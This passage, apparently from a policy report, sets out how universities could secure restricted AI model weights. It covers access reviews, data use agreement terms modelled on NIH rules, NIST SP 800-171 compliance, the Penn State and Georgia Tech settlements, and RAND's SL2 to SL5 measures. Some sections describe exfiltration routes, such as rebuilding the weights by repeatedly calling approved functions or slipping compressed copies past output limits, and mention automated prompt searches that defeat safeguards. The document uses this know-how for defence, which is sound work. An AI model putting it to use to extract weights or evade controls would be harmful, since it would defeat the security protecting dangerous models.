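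This would exclude a large part of the field. People on temporary visas earned 57.7% of US doctorates in computer science and 24.3% of those in biology in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Most have done nothing to deserve suspicion. Many labs would have to choose between the weights and their students, and some of the people best able to find a model's dangers would never study it. OSTP also wanted its guidelines to protect research "without exacerbating xenophobia, prejudice, or discrimination".

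Broad restrictions also delay research. At Penn State, Read objected to a proposal to require federal approval for nearly every element of a research project because it would slow low-risk collaborations. Read asked the government to focus on high-risk activities and relationships instead.

A serious argument for considering nationality is that some governments put pressure on citizens abroad, for example through relatives at home, so a student may be a real risk without wanting to steal. Zheng and Ding were both Chinese nationals, but prosecutions are a poor guide to who steals research, because the Justice Department ran a programme from 2018 to 2022 that looked specifically for cases connected with China. Checking nationality would also not have identified Roth, an American, as a risk.

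Limiting access by role and need deals with much of the same risk without singling anyone out. Of the 15 people in the example lab, perhaps three need the weights themselves. The others can work with the model's outputs or send requests to a copy that one of the three runs. A foreign government that wanted the weights would then have three people to approach instead of 15, and the lab would have to monitor only those three. Limiting access won't show whether one of them is under pressure, so the lab still needs logs and limits on copying for all three.

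Export-control law sometimes requires a licence before a foreign national may see certain technology. The university's export-control office should decide whether a particular model falls under that law, and the steward shouldn't guess from an applicant's nationality.

### A procedure for joining, reviewing and leaving

The lab should set an end date for each person's access on the day it grants that access, so that the access ends even if everyone forgets the person has left. At Illinois and San Antonio, people who left kept their access because someone had to remove it and no one did.

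| Time | What happens | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The professor explains why the person needs the weights, and someone outside the lab approves the request. The person gets an individual account that expires with the contract or after a year, whichever comes first. | Request, approval and expiry date |
| Every year | A reviewer from outside the lab asks whether each user still needs the weights, looks for stray copies and reads the lab's new papers. | The list of users before and after, with a reason for each name that remains |
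| Notice of departure | The lab decides who will take over the person's experiments and files. | List of files and their new owners |
| Last day | Administrators remove the person's access, and the lab collects keys, cards and equipment. | Time of each removal, and a failed test login |
| Within a month of departure | The reviewer checks the person's file access and transfers over the past year. | Signed note of what the reviewer found |

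Each year, the reviewer has to check whether each person still needs access to the weights. At Illinois, reviewers of the health record system checked only whether people who hadn't logged in for a year still worked at the university. A check like that would miss a student who has moved to another project but still opens the weights occasionally. The reviewer should also record the result. At UT Austin, auditors asked five units for proof that they had completed their access reviews, and none could provide it.

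The University of Delaware has a useful tool for such reviews. According to its *Account Audit Portal*, a contact person in each research group decides whether each member keeps or loses an account on each cluster. If someone loses an account, the contact also decides whether to delete their files or give them to someone else. The contact can also transfer the files to the whole group and tick a box that lets every member read and change them. If a leaver's files include a fine-tuned copy of the weights, ticking that box would give all 15 people in the lab access to it.

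On a person's last day, administrators should remove them from the access group and end any sessions or jobs they still have running. Linux normally reads group membership at login, so those sessions and jobs would otherwise keep their old permissions. Administrators should then cancel the person's SSH keys and download tokens, and change any shared passwords the person knew.

The final check should go back a full year because people who plan to take something may do it long before they resign. Ding finished the main uploads about eight months before leaving Google, so a search of the last month would have missed them. Having leavers sign a statement that no copies remain removes any excuse later, but labs can't rely on the statement alone, since Ding signed one too.

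To check whether a lab follows the procedure, the steward can ask for the names of everyone who left in the past year and compare their leaving dates with when the system removed their access. The lab should take those names from its own approval records as well as the payroll, which won't include the summer visitor.

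## Writing the security terms and checking that they are met

A steward can use a data use agreement to make binding rules about who may use the weights and what happens when someone leaves the lab. University lawyers and grant offices know these contracts well, so the steward can reuse much of the wording from existing agreements. It will also need new terms, because a lab can make dozens of new weights files from the original. The steward must also decide how much proof of security to require before sending the weights.

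### What universities already agree to

According to Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data*, researchers who want restricted data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may face rules on who can open it, what they can use it for, where they can store it, whether they can share it, how they report incidents, and how they return or destroy it.

NIH's agreement for human genomic data shows how such rules work. The applicant must be a professor or hold a similar rank, so students and postdocs can't apply. An official who can bind the university also signs. The application names a senior IT official, who should have the authority to enforce the security rules. NIH grants access for one year and only for the project described in the application, and collaborators at other universities must apply separately.

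If the data leaks, or someone shares it without permission, the university must tell NIH within 24 hours of identifying the incident and send a detailed report within three business days. NIH may conduct its own investigation, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. When the project closes, the university must destroy all copies of the data, including those on cloud services, but it may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum needed to support its published results.

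The rule on users is too loose for restricted weights. Anyone who works on the project under the professor's direct supervision becomes an approved user, so all 15 people in the example lab could qualify without NIH reviewing each one. An agreement for weights should name each user.

NIH also posts the professor's name, university and project description online. This lets the public see who is using volunteers' data, but doing the same for restricted weights would give hackers like those in the Mabna case a list of professors to target.

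The genomic agreement contains few technical requirements of its own. It refers instead to a separate NIH security document, which requires compliance with NIST SP 800-171, the US standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on outside organisations' computers. A steward can refer to the same standard, but should first find out what a university means when it claims to comply.

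### Three sets of terms compared

NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) contains standard terms for NIH's other restricted data. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is stricter with genetic data from its national health survey, NHANES. Researchers can use that data only at a secure site, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

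| Subject | NIH genomic agreement | NIH standard terms | CDC rules for restricted NHANES genetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | University or cloud systems that meet NIH's security rules | The same | A secure site in CDC's Research Data Center network |
| Sharing | Only with approved users; the rule also covers data derived from the original | Only with approved users; no explicit mention of derived data | Nothing leaves the site if it contains individual records, could identify someone or doesn't match the approved question |
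| Researcher moves to another university | Must close the project first | The same, and the university must alert NIH if the researcher leaves without doing so | The researcher has no copy to take |
| Breach | Notice within 24 hours, written report within three business days | The same | The researcher must report it to CDC |
| End of project | Destroy all copies and derived data, with an exception for supporting published results | Destroy all copies and versions, with an exception for legal duties | The researcher has no copy to destroy |

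For weights, the most important difference is how the terms treat derived data. If a steward copied NIH's standard terms, a lab could argue that a model it had fine-tuned was a new file, not a copy. The genomic agreement makes that argument much harder. The standard terms handle departures better, because they make the university responsible for reporting a researcher who leaves without closing the project. The guidebook also bars one person from acting as both applicant and signing official, which would have been a useful check on a professor like Roth.

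CDC's approach removes several problems, but few researchers use it. CDC has approved 12 requests for the survey's restricted genetic data since fiscal year 2018, while NIH received about 47,200 requests for its restricted data in fiscal year 2023 alone. Much of the gap must be because NIH holds far more data, but having to work at a secure site probably also deters some researchers.

A university could set up something similar for a small biology model by keeping it on an offline computer in a locked room. The agreement would identify the room and the computer, list everyone with a key, and ban phones and portable drives. It would also need a version of CDC's rule about what leaves the site. Someone outside the project could check that each exported file was a chart, a table or text, not part of the model.

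### What NIST SP 800-171 covers

NIST drew the SP 800-171 standard from its larger SP 800-53 catalogue, according to *NIST SP 800-171*, a guide from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), whose members run university computing centres. Revision 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families. The table groups the families by what they would mean for a weights file.

| Families in revision 2 | What they cover |
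|---|---|
| Access control; identification and authentication | Who can open the file, and how they prove their identity |
| Audit and accountability | Records of what each user did |
| Configuration management; maintenance; system and information integrity | Settings, repairs, patches and protection against malicious software |
| Media protection; physical protection | Drives, backups and rooms |
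| Awareness and training; personnel security | Training, screening and the removal of access when people leave |
| Incident response | Detecting, handling and reporting break-ins |
| Risk assessment; security assessment | Scanning for flaws and testing whether the controls work |
| System and communications protection | Network boundaries and encryption |

Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which NIST published in May 2024, has fewer requirements than revision 2 but more families, with 97 requirements in 17 families. The new families cover planning, the purchase of systems and services, and risks from suppliers. Revision 3 isn't an easier standard, because by CASC's count an organisation has to address about 390 detailed objectives, compared with 320 under revision 2. NIH asks for revision 3 but accepts revision 2, which the Defense Department still uses.

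To apply the standard, a university first decides which machines, people and rooms handle the sensitive files. It then writes a system security plan that explains how they meet each requirement. For each unmet requirement, it writes a plan of action and milestones, which sets out what the university will do and by when.

Most universities build a separate environment for sensitive files instead of bringing the whole campus up to SP 800-171, according to CASC. A university that says it complies with the standard therefore usually means that one system on campus does. The steward should ask for the plan that covers the machine where the weights will be kept and check that it includes every other place the file will go, from the computer that downloads it to the backup server, because the university's claim doesn't cover machines outside the plan.

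### What "compliant" means to NIH

NIH has required users of its controlled-access genomic data to follow NIST SP 800-171 since 25 January 2025. Users must attest that their institution complies (NIH, 2024). Those outside the United States who can't use SP 800-171 may attest to the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead. At Washington University in St. Louis, both the investigator and the university must attest, according to WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025).

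Many universities weren't ready for the rule. COGR, an association of research universities, reports in *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that NIH refused a request for more time but agreed to let institutions "deviate" from some controls. CASC says more than half of its members adapted an environment already built for health records.

NIH also treats institutions as compliant if they have a plan to comply. Under the ABCD Study's *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), researchers who want data from this large study of child brain development must tick a box to attest that the data will be secure under SP 800-171 or the international equivalent. The statement adds that institutions with plans of action and milestones "will be considered compliant".

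NIH sets no fixed deadline for completing those plans. The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) records NIH's answer that the time allowed for fixing gaps depends on the organisation, which should act "without unreasonable delay".

Suppose a lab meets 80 of the 110 requirements in revision 2 and has set dates for meeting the other 30, which include a second login check. Under the ABCD wording, the professor could truthfully tick the box. NIH may have had good reason to accept this, since a strict rule could have suddenly stopped a lot of medical research. A steward sending out weights for the first time has no existing research to interrupt, so it can require the most important controls to be working before the file arrives. Those should include individual accounts, a second login check, encryption, current patches, and logs that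 an intruder on the machine can't alter. The steward should agree with the lab on dates for closing the remaining gaps, and stop access if the lab misses those dates.

### Who checks

NIH doesn't routinely check whether attestations are true. GAO found that NIH reviews an institution's security only when it has reason to suspect an incident. From July 2018 to May 2024, NIH confirmed 40 violations of its genomic data rules, seven of them security breaches such as compromised servers. It learned of the violations from annual reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers.

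Seven breaches in almost six years is low for a programme of this size, but without inspections NIH can't tell how many others went unreported. NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because the agency oversees so much research, but NIH agreed with GAO's recommendation to monitor compliance more actively.

A steward with 20 recipients can do more checking. For one study of child development, CDC officials visit research sites at least once every two years to review their data security. The visits are manageable because CDC has received only 11 requests for that study's genetic data since fiscal year 2018.

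Stewards can also make mistakes that inspecting the recipient would not fix. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined All of Us, an NIH programme that holds many volunteers' health and genetic data. The audit found that NIH had not told the data centre's operator about national security concerns that the operator needed to know about to choose the right controls. A steward that expects a criminal group or a foreign state to want its weights should likewise tell the university.

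The Defense Department planned to require outside checks through CMMC, its certification scheme for contractors. Level 2 of CMMC follows SP 800-171, and CASC expected universities with sensitive defence information to need an outside audit every three years, starting in 2026. The requirement was due to begin on 10 November, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Cummings (*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026) reports that the department suspended that deadline in July and set up a task force to reduce the scheme's cost and paperwork.

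Wakeman (2026) explains in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that contractors must still assess themselves. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the scheme's problems.

Assessors were scarce even before the suspension. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) puts their number at around 100 and cites experts who think the scheme needs thousands. There appears to be no public count of universities with a Level 2 certificate. According to its *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets*, Virginia Tech had assessed its own secure enclave at that level and expected to get an outside certificate in 2026.

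A steward therefore can't assume that a university with defence contracts has passed an audit. It should ask whether the university has a certificate or only its own assessment, and which system it covers. It can also require an outside audit as a condition of access. CASC warns that an audit can cost six figures, so a steward might share the cost or require audits only for models that need SL3.

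### The settlements with Penn State and Georgia Tech

Two universities have paid to settle allegations that they gave the Defense Department false information about their compliance with SP 800-171. The government relied on the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on its behalf and keep part of any money recovered. An organisation that breaks the law must pay three times the government's losses plus penalties, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against Georgia Institute of Technology*.

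Penn State agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations about its security under 15 contracts and subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA. The allegations, described in the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, cover 2018 to 2023. Penn State had reported that it hadn't put some controls in place, but it allegedly misstated when it would do so and failed to carry out its plans. It also allegedly used a cloud provider that didn't meet the Defense Department's requirements. The whistleblower, a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, received $250,000.

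Georgia Tech and its research corporation agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research ran without antivirus or anti-malware tools until December 2021 and had no system security plan until at least February 2020. In December 2020 the university sent the Defense Department a security score of 98 out of 110, supposedly for the whole campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide system existed and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment.

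The government also quoted a 2019 email in which the lab's head called antivirus software "a nonstarter", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. If the government's account is right, one professor's objection kept required antivirus software off the lab's computers for years. An agreement to hold model weights should therefore name an official who can disconnect the lab's computers without the professor's consent.

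Neither university admitted liability, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. Georgia Tech argued that its contracts were for basic research, which was exempt from some of the rules. The contracts in the Georgia Tech case were worth more than $30 million, and the university paid less than 3% of that. According to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025), the Justice Department didn't require either university to improve its security. The law firm Crowell's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) suggests that the government may have found it harder to prove damages against Penn State because there was no breach.

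Two cases are too few to tell how often universities attest falsely. The whistleblowers' lawyer had more than a dozen similar cases under seal in late 2025, but she didn't say how many involved universities. In both cases, the alleged problems came to light because someone who had worked on the university's security or computing went to court, and there is no sign that the Defense Department had noticed anything by checking the scores.

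The process was also slow. Georgia Tech submitted its score in December 2020, the whistleblowers sued in 2022, and the settlement came in 2025. If a lab misstated how it protected restricted weights, someone could steal them long before a case like this ended.

The False Claims Act protects government money, so it probably wouldn't apply if a private developer gave weights to a university free of charge and the university lied about its security. The developer would have to rely on the agreement itself.

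### Choosing how much proof to ask for

The Penn State allegations concern dates for fixing unmet controls, and NIH accepts such dates as part of compliance. The Georgia Tech allegations concern a score that did not apply to any real system. A steward could have discovered either problem by asking some simple questions, but not by requiring only a signature.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
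|---|---|---|
| A signed attestation | Who is responsible if the statement proves false | Any control that the signer wrongly believes is in place |
| The security plan, score and list of unmet controls | A missing plan, an overdue date, or a score for a different system | Controls that exist only on paper |
| An outside audit | Missing antivirus software or an unpatched server | Changes made after the assessor leaves |
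| Monthly user lists, patch records and access logs | A former student's open account or a late patch | Anything the logs don't record or an administrator hides |

For a model that needs SL2, the steward could accept the documents and monthly records, provided someone reads them. For a model that needs SL3, the steward should also require an outside audit and visit the lab before sending the weights. During the visit, the steward can ask an administrator to show a few controls working. Watching a removed user fail to log in takes five minutes and is better evidence than a page in the security plan.

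### Models that universities already hold under NIH's terms

Some university labs may already hold model weights under a data use agreement, because they trained the models on NIH's restricted genomic data. A generative model can memorise parts of its training data, so someone with the weights might be able to extract information about the volunteers who provided the data.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore classes such models, including their parameters, as derived data. Researchers may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users and may not keep them after the project closes, though they can renew the project if they still need them. NIH described this position as temporary until it issued fuller guidance. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly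 Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to keep models from leaking data without discouraging their development.

These rules are a useful precedent for restricted weights. University research offices have already had to accept that a contract can cover a model as well as its training data, and that a lab may have to delete a model it spent months training. The rules also make published results harder to check, because other researchers can't download the model. They can apply for the same data and train their own version, but that may be expensive.

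The precedent offers little guidance on enforcement, because NIH relies on the same attestations and annual reports as for its other data. A lab that trains a model on NIH data creates the weights itself, and NIH may not know how many versions exist. A steward that sends weights to a lab knows which file it sent, but after the first fine-tuning run it also depends on the lab to report new versions.

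A lab might also want to let outsiders use a model without giving them the file. A steward should decide in advance whether to allow this, because anyone who can send requests to a dangerous model may be able to misuse it. NIH (2025) has considered a similar question about imputation servers, which estimate missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference collection. Users upload their data and get results without seeing the collection. NIH doesn't let approved researchers build such servers from its restricted data, but it has asked for comments on allowing them under certain conditions. NIH or another federal agency would have to fund or run each server, and the operator would have to protect it against attacks designed to extract the underlying data.

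### Terms to add for restricted weights

A steward could start with NIH's genomic agreement, replace the parts about research volunteers, and add the following terms. A lawyer would need to adapt them to local law.

1. **What counts as weights.** The agreement covers the files the steward sends and every version the lab makes from them, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed models, checkpoints, and small add-on files that store only the changes. It also covers any model the lab trains to imitate the restricted model's answers.
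2. **Users.** Only people named in an annex may use the weights, each until a stated date. The annex also names the administrators who could read the files.
3. **Machines.** The weights may be only on the machines listed in the annex. The university gets the steward's approval before it moves them, and it doesn't include them in general backups.
4. **Register.** The university records every copy and version within one working day of its creation, and records its deletion.
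5. **Riskier versions.** The lab asks the steward before it removes a model's safeguards or trains it on hazardous material. The steward may require stronger protection for the result.
6. **Urgent flaws.** If attackers have a public method of exploiting a flaw in a listed machine, the university fixes the flaw or disconnects the machine within two days.
7. **Suspected intrusions.** The university phones the steward within 24 hours of suspecting that an intruder could have reached the weights. It doesn't wait for proof.
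8. **Inspection.** The steward may inspect the machines, logs and register at any reasonable time, and may order the lab to stop using the weights while it investigates.
9. **Outside requests.** The lab doesn't run the model for people outside the annex without permission. If a court or a public-records request demands the files, the university tells the steward before it responds, unless the law forbids this.
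10. **Deletion.** When the agreement ends, or when the steward asks, the university deletes every version in the register and provides evidence. It keeps no copy to support published results, because the steward keeps the original and can supply it again.

The fifth term will be unpopular with safety researchers, who often remove a model's safeguards to study them. A steward can approve such work in advance for a described project, as NIH does with research uses, so the lab doesn't have to ask before every experiment. The lab would still have to register the resulting files, which may be the most dangerous ones it has.

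Under the last term, if the steward supplies only the original model, the lab can't use it to reproduce results from a fine-tuned model it has deleted. The lab could keep its training code and data and repeat the fine-tuning, or the steward could store an encrypted copy of the fine-tuned model.

The register should show how each file relates to the others. The example below is for a 140-gigabyte model.

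| Entry | File | Made from | Location | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original weights | Steward's download | Server A | 140 GB | In use |
| 2 | Checkpoint from a training run | Entry 1 | Server A | 140 GB | Deleted 4 March |
| 3 | Finished fine-tuned model | Entry 1 | Server A | 140 GB | In use |
| 4 | Compressed copy of the fine-tuned model | Entry 3 | Server B | 35 GB | In use |

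If tests show that the fine-tuned model in entry 3 is more dangerous than the original, the lab can use the "Made from" column to see that the compressed copy on Server B, which someone might otherwise overlook, needs the same protection.

Researchers are unlikely to keep such a register by hand for long, because a training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for two days creates 48 files, or about 6.7 terabytes for this model. The training program should therefore add the entries itself, and the system should delete old checkpoints automatically unless a user has asked to keep them.

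To check the register, the steward or an outside reviewer can search the lab's storage for files that aren't listed. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, will find exact copies of the original even if someone has renamed them. It won't find a fine-tuned version, because changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so the reviewer also has to look for unusually large files and for the file formats that models use. A one-gigabyte biology model is easy to hide among ordinary research data, so it should be kept on a machine that holds little else.

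A lab can never fully prove that it has deleted the weights. NIDDK, the NIH institute for diabetes and kidney disease, considers a project closed only after it receives a certificate of destruction or disposition. The certificate makes someone take responsibility, but it doesn't prove that the data is gone. The steward can get stronger evidence if the lab encrypts every version from the start and keeps the keys on a separate device that logs their use. Destroying the keys then makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including any in a forgotten snapshot. It doesn't affect a copy that someone decrypted and took away, so the steward should read the export logs for the whole project before accepting that the weights are gone.

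## Comparing a compliant lab with the protection required

Suppose an outside auditor has confirmed that a university's secure enclave meets every requirement of NIST SP 800-171. Probably few campuses could show this today. The lab still couldn't tell a steward that it had reached SL3, because SP 800-171 or an equivalent is only one of 40 measures in RAND's overview of that level. SL3 also includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

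### How RAND treats copies outside the developer

RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection, and two of them fit a university's copy. One is research, which includes fine-tuning large trained models. The other is "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. RAND has no lighter rules for either. At SL3, anyone who works with any copy of the weights must do so in a way that makes them hard to copy.

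SL3 also allows at most 50 people to have direct access to the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 to be able to copy them. A lab with three users is far below both limits. But if a steward applies the limits to the model as a whole, 20 such labs would bring the total to 60, before counting the steward's own staff. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical.

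### The shortfall at SL2

SP 800-171 doesn't even cover all of SL2. SL2 requires users to log in with hardware security keys, which resist fake login pages, while many enclaves that comply with SP 800-171 accept weaker second checks. An accredited outside firm must try to break in before the organisation considers the system secure. The organisation must also search the network regularly for stray copies of the weights and keep a qualified team, in-house or hired, on call day and night. RIKEN shut Fugaku down at 4:30 on a Saturday morning, and a lab whose security staff work office hours might have left the intruders inside until Monday.

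None of this requires a new building or very rare expertise, so a compliant lab could probably reach SL2 within months.

### The SL3 measures one by one

The table compares the main SL3 measures with the protections at a lab whose enclave does only what SP 800-171 requires. A real lab may do better on some measures.

| SL3 measure | What RAND asks for | Compliant lab | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised standard | SP 800-171 or equivalent | Met | The auditor has confirmed it |
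| Few people with access | At most 50 with direct access, 20 able to copy | Met | The lab has three users and a few administrators |
| Central storage | A few managed locations; researchers can't make extra copies | Partly met | The enclave has a clear boundary, but users can copy files inside it |
| Dedicated devices | Machines with the weights run nothing less secure | Partly met | The enclave is separate from the campus but may serve many projects |
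| Approval by several people | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several approve each full copy | Partly met | The lab reviews changes, but one administrator can often bypass the review |
| Constant monitoring | Staff and software look for unusual activity and signs of a break-in | Partly met | The lab keeps and reviews logs, but may not inspect what users send and receive |
| Insider programme | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people with access | Partly met | The lab screens people once and trains them |
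| Physical security | Two locked doors or guarded checkpoints; frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices | Partly met | The lab has locks and visitor records but doesn't search |
| Fast updates | Critical fixes within two days on personal devices, seven on main systems | Partly met | The standard requires timely fixes but doesn't set these deadlines |
| Suppliers | Any supplier that could reach sensitive material is as secure as the organisation | Partly met | The lab assesses supplier risk but may not check each supplier |
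| Interfaces that hinder copying | Even approved users can't simply read and copy the weights | Not met | An approved user can open the file |
| Elite outside attack testing | A well-funded team with inside knowledge tries to steal the weights | Not met | An audit isn't an attack |
| Experienced security staff | At least 24 people, one with first-hand experience of state-level attackers | Not met | The standard sets no such requirement |
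| Two independent layers | Each layer holds even if the other fails completely | Not met | One administrator's account may control every defence |

A lab could close several of these gaps cheaply by reserving a machine for the weights, adding a second locked door and requiring two signatures for each change.

Security staff are harder to provide. RAND's minimum is two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger, which would mean more than 300 people at a university of Vanderbilt's size. RAND had AI companies in mind, and an offline computer with three users doesn't need 300 security staff. But even 24 staff at $100,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. By comparison, CASC cites a survey in which larger research institutions reported spending about $147,000 on IT for SP 800-171 and $66,000 on preparation and training, excluding new research computers.

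Attack testing is easier to buy. The testers RAND describes would know the system's design and code and start with an employee's login, as a dishonest student would. Gekker and colleagues report that firms sell tests that imitate SL3 attackers, often at a high price. They also warn that clients often give testers too little money or forbid too many methods. A steward could avoid that by choosing the testers and setting the rules itself.

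The insider programme would probably meet the most resistance on campus. According to Gekker and colleagues, ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they would miss debts or a foreign intelligence contact. Deeper screening every six months would be a lot to ask of a doctoral student. A confidential way to report concerns costs much less and may be worth more. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

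To have two independent layers, a lab needs a defence that still works after someone has taken over its administrators' accounts. In many enclaves those accounts control the logins, the firewall and the logs, so a thief who steals one faces no further obstacle. The lab could add a device that physically limits outgoing data and that nobody can adjust over the network. RAND would have testers attack each layer separately and would fail the whole system if either layer failed.

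### Why rules for sensitive records suit weights badly

The US government wrote SP 800-171 to protect many kinds of sensitive files, and NIH now uses it to protect genomic data, which consists of many people's records. Stealing a hundredth of those records harms roughly a hundredth of the people, so the holder has to prevent even small leaks. A hundredth of a weights file is probably useless, although RAND cautions that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. The most useful protection for weights is therefore a limit on how much anyone, including approved users, can take out. An enclave built for records concentrates instead on who may enter and what they may open.

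The rules also rely heavily on the response to a breach. A hospital that loses records can warn its patients, who can then watch their bank accounts. A defence contractor can sometimes change a stolen design. But if a lab reports the theft of weights within 24 hours, the steward still can't get the file back. A lab therefore has to put more of its effort into prevention than it would for records.

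SP 800-171 also wasn't meant to protect against state attackers on its own. The Defense Department planned a higher tier, CMMC Level 3, for contractors whose files are likely to attract patient, well-resourced attackers. RAND also includes that tier's measures in SL3, and expected them to help against persistent attackers who don't work for a state. A university with a CMMC Level 2 certificate would therefore need to do more to reach SL3.

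### What researchers need and what SL3 allows

Researchers usually load a model into a program that can read and change any of its weights. A student can then save another copy with one more line of code. SL3 prohibits this even for authorised users. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research breaks the rule because it gives the user the full weights.

RAND suggests three ways to let people work under this restriction:

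- **Approved functions.** The weights stay on a server, and users can call only functions that the security team has reviewed. For fine-tuning, a researcher's program could send in an input, receive the results from the model's final layer, and send back a signal showing how those results should change.
- **Free code with limited output.** Users can run any code they like next to the weights, but the server lets very little data out. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour.
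- **An isolated computer.** Users can run any code and see any output, but the computer has no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out of the room.

The table shows how some common studies could run under these restrictions.

| Study | What the researcher needs | How it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether the model answers dangerous questions | Text in, text out | Approved functions |
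| Searching automatically for prompts that defeat safeguards | Signals showing how a change to the input would change the output | Approved functions, for trusted researchers only |
| Fine-tuning by a standard method | A way to send examples and test the result | Approved functions, with the new weights kept on the server |
| Checking whether an internal signal predicts false answers | The model's internal numbers for many inputs | Free code with limited output, with the analysis done on the server |
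| Exploring the model with new interpretability tools | Freedom to read and change any part | An isolated computer, or free code with limited output if the model is very large |
| Merging the model with another | Both complete files | An isolated computer |

The first four could all run without giving the researcher a file. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, likewise argue that different kinds of evaluation need different levels of access, each with its own security risks. Their paper drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers outside testing of closed frontier models and excludes models with narrow uses, so it is less useful to a biology lab.

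Approved functions are safe only if users can't combine or repeat them to extract the weights. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that reads a single weight. A user could rebuild the file by calling it billions of times. A researcher allowed to choose any formula for scoring the model's output during training could also use that formula to extract weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips can't prevent attacks that combine several permitted operations. Someone therefore has to review each new function, and researchers with new methods have to wait for that review.

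Letting researchers run any code while limiting its output gives them more flexibility, but they have to plan what to export. A 70-billion-parameter model built like Llama produces 8,192 numbers at each layer for every token, or about 16 kilobytes. With a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a researcher could export one layer's numbers for 24 tokens each hour, about one sentence. The researcher would have to analyse the numbers on the server and export only a chart or a short table.

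The limit also has to be lower for smaller models. RAND suggests letting out less data per year than 1% of the weights' size. It also recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could compress them or take only the most useful part. The table applies both rules.

| Model file | Total output allowed per year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 GB | 2.7 MB |
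| 140 gigabytes | 140 MB | 380 KB |
| 1 gigabyte | 1 MB | 2.7 KB |

For the one-gigabyte biology model, the whole lab could export about one page of plain text a day. RAND acknowledges that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It also suggests a looser limit of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, but that suits only very large models. At that rate, three researchers together could export a 140-gigabyte model, compressed to 35 gigabytes, in a year.

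A small, dangerous model therefore belongs on an isolated computer. RAND considers this option promising for flexible research but expensive and hard to scale. Scaling matters less when three people share a model that runs on one workstation. They could test any method they liked and take notes on paper, since printing the model would take more than 300,000 pages at about three kilobytes a page. But they couldn't install a missing program from the internet or share the screen with a colleague elsewhere. Given these limits, some researchers would find a less dangerous model more useful.

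### What SL4 and SL5 add

| Subject | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Physically separate machines with a few controlled connections | An isolated network, or a sealed device that can't output the weights |
| Data leaving | A hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size per year | On an isolated network, several people approve each removal, up to 50 GB a month in total |
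| Running the model | Confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory and lets only audited code use them | The same, with mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |
| The room | Neither one person nor two can enter without further approval; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspections of equipment |
| Software and equipment | Only reviewed software; audited hardware | Made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |
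| Security staff | About 100, at least ten with first-hand experience of state-level attackers | The same, plus a dedicated team looking for unknown flaws |
| People with access | Vetting like that for US nuclear weapons personnel | The same, plus protection against threats and extortion |
| Independent layers | Four | Eight |

Under SL4, RAND also calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights. A university is a third party to the steward, so read literally, this rule forbids sending the university a copy. On-premises deployment is compatible with the rule only if the university can run the model without being able to read the weights. The lab would need hardware that keeps the weights secret from its own users and administrators. SL4 requires such hardware to withstand physical attack, and current AI chips don't offer that protection.

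*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's output that would help an operator move from SL3 to SL4. They are meant to make stealing the weights undetected take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The checks could help an operator whose users see only the model's answers, but they wouldn't stop a lab member who can open the weight file.

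An ordinary university department can't meet SL4. Even if it could pay for 100 security staff, it would have to give up much of its usual software, since RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL4 in two to three years with private investment, and a university is unlikely to do it faster.

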